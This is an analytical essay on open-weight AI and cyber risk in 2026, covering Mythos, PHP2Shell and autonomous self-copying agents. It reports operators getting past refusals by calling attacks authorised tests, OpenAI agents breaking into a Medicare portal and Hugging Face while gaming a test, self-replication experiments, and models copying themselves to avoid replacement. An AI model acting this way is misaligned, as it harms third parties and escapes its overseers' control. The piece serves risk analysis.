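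Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious flaws recorded in the software of 21 notable organisations was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The increase doesn't show how much better Mythos was than earlier models, because Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use and they were searching much harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already used several AI tools on it. Mythos then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

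Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a large advance in building attacks, but earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. If so, defenders could have done much of this work before April with models anyone could buy. Anthropic's announcement gave them a better tool, but also the money and alarm to start searching.

Finding a flaw helps only once users have installed a fix, and publishing the fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview turned eight of 18 recent Firefox patches and eight of 21 Windows patches into working attacks without human help. People can already exploit flaws quickly in some cases. SecurityWeek's *Critical GitLab Flaw Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* reports that the software company GitLab patched a critical flaw on 17 August, and that attackers were using it about two days after its disclosure.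 In Landolt's model, full installation of a fix takes nine weeks.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, suggest that a lead of a few weeks may have been enough for defenders against Mythos, because companies such as Mozilla could fix their own software quickly. They contrast this with biology, where vaccines and stockpiles take far longer. Their view is most plausible for a browser that updates itself, and less so for software that thousands of separate organisations must update by hand. By August it was clear that many flaws remained. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found 2,436 more in 269 projects. These had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years, and Z.ai had made only 53 of them public, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Developers may have quietly fixed some of the others, but outsiders can't tell how many.

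### The October disclosures

Researchers found the two PHP flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, with the help of AI models. The flaws were about ten years old, and PHP runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. This news and several other serious disclosures in the same weeks led some security experts to call the month "Black October". *AISN #84* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes growing worries about a "hackpocalypse", in which hackers with AI could take down large parts of the internet.

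Some attackers had started before the patch. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the announcement. Either the details had leaked or somebody else had found the same flaws. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day.

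Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any of these attempts succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to progress much faster. Even so, Japanese banks and airlines took services offline as a precaution, so the disclosure cost money before any confirmed break-in.

The situation was similar on 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts, but they came from only about 600 addresses, or some 80 each. The best evidence of success was 35 break-ins on decoy servers that a researcher had set up to be easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

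On the same day, the US cyber agency CISA added the flaws to its list of those under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix them, Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. The caution was reasonable because another security firm, Trail of Bits, had built a reliable attack that it kept private, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Criminals who built a similar attack would still have found plenty of targets.

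The October disclosures are therefore mixed evidence on whether the head start worked. AI helped researchers find flaws that could have stayed secret until a criminal or spy found them. But six months after Glasswing began, software used by most websites still contained two serious flaws, and some attackers knew of them before the public did.

### Losses and the Binance theft

Disclosures rise when defenders search harder, so only losses can show whether attackers are doing more harm. Americans reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2024, up from $12.5 billion in 2023. The centre publishes each year's total the following spring, so the 2026 figure is not yet out. It will be hard to interpret because losses were already growing by a third a year before Mythos existed, and most of the money went to fraudsters who deceived their victims without exploiting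 any software flaw.

The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes an operation linked to two extortion groups that targeted an estimated 62 organisations. AI agents carried out the intrusions while a person approved each step. When a model refused, the operator described the work as an authorised security test. The operation used commercial models hosted by an outside company, so it didn't depend on downloadable models. Much of its success came from reused passwords. In one case, a single password opened the victim's servers, backups and security systems.

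It can be hard to tell what AI contributed to an attack, as the largest reported loss of the autumn shows. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, equal to 38 percent of all losses reported to the FBI in 2024. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's account of Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

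That tool belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element and that no other step needed AI. If Segal is right, the theft provides evidence about the danger of giving AI tools access to valuable systems, but little about attackers' access to models.

Even if the attackers used AI of their own, only part of the loss would be due to it. If the group had a 50 percent chance of success without AI and a 60 percent chance with it, a sixth of the expected loss, or about $1 billion, would be due to AI. Slower diffusion might not have prevented even that. Commey expects sophisticated adversaries, which would include a state-backed group, to find a substitute soonest, and the group may have begun its months of preparation before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters.

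The figures that people cite as evidence of an AI hacking crisis measure very different things:

| Evidence | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, by late May | Over 10,000 serious flaws | Discoveries by defenders |
| PHP2Shell traffic at Cloudflare | Millions | Attempts, many of them repeated |
| PHP2Shell on decoy servers | 35 | Successes under easy conditions |
| Extortion with AI agents | About 62 organisations | Targets |
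| Binance theft | $6.3 billion | Money stolen, with AI's role disputed |

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

As soon as Anthropic announced Mythos, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued against the alarm over open-weight models in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He guessed that a model of Mythos's size would need about 100 high-end chips, at a cost of around $10,000 a day, plus specialised software to run it as an agent. Most of the people who could download such a model would therefore be unable to use it. He expected it to strengthen the best attackers without giving every teenager a devastating weapon.

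The cost argument weakened within months. Lambert had assumed a model with eight trillion parameters, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion and uses only 40 billion of them at a time. The skill argument has held up better. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a security consultant says that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals, but that much AI-made malware was poor and most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

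In early October, Lambert went further and wrote that an open-weight Mythos in April "would've been fine". He believed GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and he saw little public evidence of a change more than a month after Z.ai published the model's parameters. He thought an accidental release in April would have caused a clear increase in incidents, but that this would have been an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

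His comparison has three weaknesses. GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at building working attacks, so its release did not fully test what an open-weight Mythos would do. It also arrived after defenders had spent almost five months finding and fixing flaws that an attacker could have used in April. Finally, the observation period was short. If open models this strong caused a major disruption once every two years on average, there would still be a 92 percent chance of seeing none between late August and the end of October.

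Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October, after the PHP disclosures, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He quotes three warnings from April. Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic wrote that the consequences could be severe for economies, public safety and national security. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would learn of previously unknown flaws in almost all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable than the other two, though he thinks the chaos has so far mainly affected companies that run large digital services.

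Lambert largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it and isn't a security expert. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an attack on Firefox, for example, but a real attacker would still have had to get victims to visit a malicious website.

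Wiblin had already answered a critic who made a similar point about the lack of disasters. He withdrew his description of Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", since the best-protected phones and servers might still resist it, but he kept his main conclusion that AI had become a very serious matter for security. He argued that the absence of visible disasters could mean that safeguards were working, that most break-ins remained secret or that criminals were slow to change their methods. The first explanation doesn't apply to GLM-5.3, because it was released openly. The other two still do, and both would lead us to expect harm to appear later.

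Other predictions fall between disaster and "fine". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman's forecast is close to Lambert's, and they differ mainly in how bad they think an acceleration would be.

Delaying the release would still be valuable if it only accelerated cybercrime. If an open-weight Mythos would have increased cybercrime by a fifth, publishing it in April instead of late August would have added almost a month's worth of ordinary cybercrime. Lambert's argument weakens the claim that restriction averted a catastrophe, but not the claim that it prevented many smaller harms.

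Open models also help defenders, and Lambert believes that they balance attack and defence. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* similarly argues that open models give defenders the kinds of tools attackers can already obtain. The company itself used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped leading US models from helping. This is good evidence that badly designed safeguards can obstruct defenders, but developers could also solve that problem by giving verified defenders fuller access to closed models.

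### Why most cyber harm grows with each attacker

Cybercrime is mostly a per-actor risk because attackers have many separate victims. Extorting one hospital does not prevent the extortion of another, and the same gang can attack again next month. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) notes that most cyber events affect a narrowly defined set of victims.

Attackers do share a limited stock of flaws, so the risk is a mix of the first-attacker and per-actor structures. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that current models can find, and each attacker finds ten of them at random. Ten attackers will together find about 65 different flaws, and fifty will find nearly all 100. The number of flaws known to attackers therefore levels off as more people gain access, much as the chance of at least one attack does in the first-attacker structure.

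The harm levels off more slowly, because several attackers can use the same flaw against different victims until those victims install a fix. If installation takes months, each attacker can do nearly as much harm as the one before. For example, attackers used EternalBlue in a second major attack more than three months after its patch was released. If everyone installed fixes within hours, a secret flaw could often be used only once, and each further attacker would add less harm.

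Defenders search for the same flaws as attackers. If they fix 60 of the 100 flaws at random, an attacker who would have found ten usable flaws finds only four. If similar models tend to find the same flaws first, the attacker may find none, and a head start then helps defenders much more than the share of flaws fixed suggests. The curl result fits this second case, since earlier tools had left Mythos little to find. Z.ai's 2,436 flaws and the PHP disclosures show that, across all software, many flaws still remained months after Glasswing began. Programmers also keep adding flaws in new code.

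A small number of skilled groups may also do most of the harm. If ten gangs cause 80 percent of losses and a thousand minor criminals cause the rest, doubling the number of minor criminals would raise total losses by 20 percent, while making the gangs 50 percent more productive would raise them by 40 percent. In that case, slowing the spread of AI tools to beginners would prevent less harm than keeping the best tools from established gangs.

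Established criminals can spread a capability themselves. The operator of the extortion scheme described by The Hacker News also supplied infrastructure to partners, who didn't need the same skills. The need for human approval limited the number of victims. The operator's records contain 8,257 messages, about 133 for each targeted organisation. AI systems that attacked without waiting for a person could remove that limit. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), an unnamed source says that Mythos could find more flaws than earlier models with less careful instructions, which would also reduce the skill required.

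Governments may respond to early harm in ways that prevent later harm. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that criminals with open models will cause billions of dollars in damage, after which the public will panic and governments will ban such models, long before the internet collapses. On this view, there is no need to put political effort into restrictions in advance. That assumes a ban would still work after the damage had begun. A ban could stop new releases, but it couldn't recall the old ones, and the page for GLM-5.3 recorded 410,074 downloads in one month. Those copies would remain useful to attackers as long as victims left flaws unpatched.

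One attacker could be enough if the attack were a worm, which spreads by itself. A worm would need a flaw that could be exploited reliably on many differently configured machines, and by 26 October no attacker had publicly done this with PHP2Shell. Suppose that each infected computer would infect five others if nobody had installed the patch. Once more than 80 percent of owners have installed it, each infection causes fewer than one other on average, and the worm dies out. Extra time to install patches can therefore prevent this kind of attack almost completely, even if nearly a fifth of computers remain exposed.

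Infrastructure is harder to protect in this way. Sivesind quotes a security executive who expects cheap open models to do the most damage to industrial control systems, cameras and building equipment, because the owners of this equipment often don't know what they have and rarely update it. An attack on one power grid could do more harm than years of ordinary extortion. But other grids would still be vulnerable, so a second attacker could do similar damage to another one. The first attack would do nearly all the harm only if the failure spread from one system to most of the others.

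## Incidents and scenarios involving autonomous agents

The formal models count people and assume that each can do roughly one person's worth of harm. That assumption works badly for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, because one operator can run thousands of them at once. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a single set of tests, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

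Exposure therefore depends on the number of operators, the number of copies each one runs and how long the copies run. Computing power may limit exposure more than the number of operators does. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting a chip that can run a small but capable open-weight model at $1 to $2 an hour. A thousand agents, each with its own chip, would cost about $0.7 million to $1.4 million a month, or less if several agents shared a chip.

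Suppose ten gangs can each afford a thousand agents and a thousand hobbyists can each afford one. The gangs then run 10,000 of the 11,000 agents. Keeping the model from half the hobbyists removes less than 5 percent of the agents, while stopping one gang removes 9 percent. If the supply of chips is fixed, new operators mostly outbid existing ones, and the total number of agents hardly changes.

How harm adds up also depends on whether an agent can keep running after its operator stops. If it can't, harm grows with each operator, as in the per-actor structure. If it can obtain its own computing power and copy itself, one release may be enough. If several such agents compete for the same computers and victims, later releases add less harm.

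### Three incidents

In the three best-documented cases, the agents depended on a model running on its developer's computers, so the developer could stop them.

| | Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the agents | A Chinese state-sponsored group, using Anthropic's Claude | OpenAI's research team | OpenAI, during security tests |
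| Misuse or accident | Misuse | Accident | Accident |
| How far they spread | About 30 targets, with a handful of successful intrusions | One government portal confirmed | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems, plus customers' accounts or applications at two other companies |
| How it ended | Anthropic banned the accounts | The agent stopped before anyone noticed the breach | Many runs ended, Hugging Face removed the intruders, and OpenAI later shut down the main model |
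| Known harm | Stolen data | Access to non-public files | Access to internal data, credentials and private code |

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the only deliberate attack of the three. The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours on an intrusion, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At that pace, one person could supervise between 6 and 120 intrusions at once.

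Claude sometimes invented data or reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything, which limited the gain from using it. Anthropic banned the accounts over ten days, but it found signs that the group had already passed its access to other teams. Banning accounts can't undo what an agent has already done, and it wouldn't have been possible at all if the group had used an open-weight model.

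*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that on 19 June an OpenAI agent doing an ordinary research task on medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another. The agent read program files and settings, but OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patients' records or kept its access. OpenAI discovered this only in August, while reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed the Australian government on 10 September, almost 12 weeks after the breach.

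The full extent of the breach was still uncertain when the prime minister announced it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported no evidence of a wider compromise of the agency's network, but said that investigations were continuing. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

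The Hugging Face intrusion was much larger. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. Some of the test tasks were impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. METR relied heavily on AI to read the very long transcripts and warns that this analysis was often unreliable, so the figures are approximate.

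According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to go from one compromised process to administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the company hosts for the public.

Most of the activity stopped when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and had stopped all use of the research model by 25 July. Being able to shut agents down helps only if the operator notices the problem and decides to act, and OpenAI could have acted earlier. On 27 June, an alert had led its staff to agents misusing the same internal software during the same kind of test, but they decided not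 to stop the run.

The two accidents provide little evidence of how many people would deliberately launch such agents, because the number of accidents depends on how many agents run and how often they exceed their instructions, not on malicious intent. Both accidents happened inside OpenAI, so keeping its models from outsiders would not have prevented them.

These cases show what agents can do without their usual restraints. In a later test, OpenAI found that its normal product settings could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. A malicious operator with an open-weight model could leave such restraints out, and OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately adopt large groups of agents. Three cases are not enough to estimate how often that will happen. The espionage campaign and the Medicare breach became public because a developer investigated its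 own records, which a criminal running a downloaded model has no reason to do. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, but learned whose agents were responsible only when OpenAI got in touch.

### When one release is enough

The spread of an agent that copies itself, like that of a pathogen, depends on R, which here means the average number of further copies each copy makes before it stops running. If R is above 1, the number of copies from a single release can keep growing after the operator has lost interest or been imprisoned.

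An agent could rent computers or break into them. Renting a chip at the prices above costs $24 to $48 a day, so each copy would have to earn more than that to pay for further copies. Air and colleagues tested breaking in instead, so their results don't show whether an agent could support itself financially.

In one set of experiments, an agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent. Both copied an open-weight model because they had no access to their own parameters. The small open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33 percent of attempts. In one demonstration, it spread from one machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41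 minutes without human help.

The servers were easy to attack because each had a single simple flaw and no security software, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Few servers on the internet have chips that can run these models, and Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle to spread outside the laboratory.

Another team released an AI worm on a test network of 33 machines. In a week without human involvement, it broke into nearly three-quarters of them, according to Fortune (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that the worm gained high-level access to 23 machines on average and started a copy on 88 percent of those, over about five generations. If each generation grew by the same factor, about 20 copies in five generations implies an R of about 1.5. R was probably higher at first, when more machines were still uninfected.

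That figure doesn't apply to real networks. The researchers had given every machine at least one known flaw. Only five machines had chips suitable for running the model, so in the main runs the worm used a shared pool of computing power. When the team separately tested copying the model onto a machine with such a chip, 69 percent of attempts succeeded.

Expensive chips may soon be less of a barrier to self-replication. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested small models on the kind of hardware found in smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps for copying themselves but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete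 the whole process in simplified tests, and Zhou and Freeman expect small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

Ryan Greenblatt's condition for considering open release harmful is that models can copy themselves and survive without human help. This condition has been partly met in the laboratory. The evidence on survival is much weaker, because survival depends on how quickly people find and remove the copies.

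Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of such an agent to double every few days. Let T be the doubling time without removals, and L the average time before a copy is removed. Then R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, is L × ln 2 / T. To keep R below 1, defenders must remove copies within an average of 1.44 doubling times.

| Doubling time without removal | R if copies last 1 day | R if copies last 10 days | R if copies last 100 days |
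|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1.4 | 14 | 139 |
| 3 days | 0.23 | 2.3 | 23 |
| 7 days | 0.10 | 0.99 | 9.9 |

Companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a figure that Air and colleagues cite from the security firm Mandiant. At that speed, companies could barely contain an agent that doubles every week, and could not contain one that doubles every three days. The owner of a cheap television box might never notice an intrusion.

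The 12-hour row is roughly what the experiments by Air and colleagues would imply if suitable targets were plentiful. In their fully self-directed runs, the larger Qwen model succeeded in two of 32 attempts. At one attempt an hour, that success rate gives a doubling time of about 11 hours. With so few successes, the true rate could be from about 2 to 20 percent, and the doubling time from under four hours to almost two days. Time spent finding targets would make the doubling time longer.

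### Whether anyone would release one

An agent might copy itself because a person told it to or to pursue a goal of its own. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that success on its self-copying tests rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, though no model attempted it spontaneously. In other experiments they cite, models tried to copy themselves, but usually in specific situations, such as after being told a new model would replace them. The outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents than about agents acting on their own.

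METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people's knowledge. Starting such a group is much easier than keeping it running once the company starts looking for it.

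If only humans release self-copying agents, the number of people with access still matters until one of them succeeds. When R is well above 1, the chance of at least one lasting release is given by the first-attacker formula, 1 − e^(−Λ), where Λ is the expected number of lasting releases. A determined operator could start hundreds of copies at once, so few serious attempts would fail through bad luck alone.

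### Several agents competing for the same computers

In the simplest epidemiological model that allows reinfection, an agent with an R of 3 spreads until it occupies two-thirds of the vulnerable computers, even though owners keep removing it. At that point, only a third of its attempts to spread reach an uninfected computer, so each copy produces one replacement on average and growth stops.

A second agent with the same R would also average only one new copy per copy, so its numbers wouldn't grow. A better agent, with an R of 4, would average 1.33, so it would gradually displace the older one and raise the occupied share from 67 to 75 percent. Another release of the same capability therefore adds little harm, but a more capable model can still add more. Delaying stronger open-weight models would keep some of its value even after one agent had escaped control.

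These results assume that two agents can't share a computer and that either would do the same harm with it. In practice, one operator might use the computers to steal passwords and another to shut down hospitals. The second release would then do a lot of new harm even if the number of infected computers stayed the same. Attackers also compete only partly for victims, because a hospital that has paid one extortionist can still lose its data to another.

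### Many builders before one safe system

*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a more extreme scenario, in which a very large number of people become able to build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone can build a safe version. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

She thinks this is most likely if safe AGI is considerably harder to build and if progress depends more on software than on computing power. It is also more likely if individuals' computing power grows quickly and unsafe AGI needs only a straightforward extension of existing methods. Organisations would also have to be bad at keeping software secret, perhaps because their security is weak or others are willing to use extortion. Her main evidence is that small teams were already reproducing large organisations' results with far fewer resources. She presents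 the scenario as an intuition and asks readers whether it deserves to be taken seriously.

The evidence since 2020 is mixed. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and the cost of a given capability keeps falling, as Bergal expected. But the most advanced models have become more expensive to train and run, so a few rich developers would probably build the first AGI. Many others could have one only later, or immediately if somebody published the parameters.

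The scenario therefore depends on whether safety research catches up before the capability spreads. If AGI spread with the same four-to-seven-month lag as hacking capabilities, developers would have about half a year after the first unsafe system to produce a safe one. Slowing diffusion by a year would triple that time. The extra year would be decisive if safety research needed 12 more months, but would only postpone the problem if the research needed ten years.

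Builders in this scenario could cause harm just by being careless or mistaken about whether their system is safe, which is probably far more common than wanting to kill millions of people. Suppose one builder in ten would run an unsafe system. The chance that at least one does is 27 percent with three builders, 65 percent with ten and 99.5 percent with fifty. If one such system could do irreversible harm, restrictions would have to keep the number of builders very low. Cutting the number from ten to three would more than halve the chance that someone runs an unsafe system, but cutting it from a thousand to a hundred would barely change that chance.

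### Whether defenders' agents could contain a release

Bergal also considers a variant in which somebody builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect people from the unsafe systems that follow. More optimistic people expect defenders' agents to provide that protection. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that a system that can stop one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

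His company's experience gives some support to his view. AI-assisted monitoring first detected the July intrusion, and AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that Hugging Face says would usually take days. Defenders might also have time to respond to a self-copying agent, because one that doubled every three days would take about 60 days to grow from a single copy to a million. If defenders' agents cut the average life of a copy from ten days to one, R would fall from 2.3 to 0.23.

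Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. An AI worm can adapt too. Fortune reports that the worm on the 33-machine network read newly published security warnings and worked out how to exploit the flaws they described. Installing one patch would have protected a computer from WannaCry's main method of spreading, but a single patch might not stop an agent that can look for another flaw.

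Defenders' agents also protect only the computers whose owners use them. Suppose they guard 80 percent of vulnerable computers and remove copies there within a day, while copies on the other 20 percent last 100 days. If the agent doubles every three days and picks its targets at random, R is 4.8, almost entirely because of the unguarded computers. To bring R below 1, defenders would have to guard more than 96 percent of vulnerable computers, including the ovens and television boxes.
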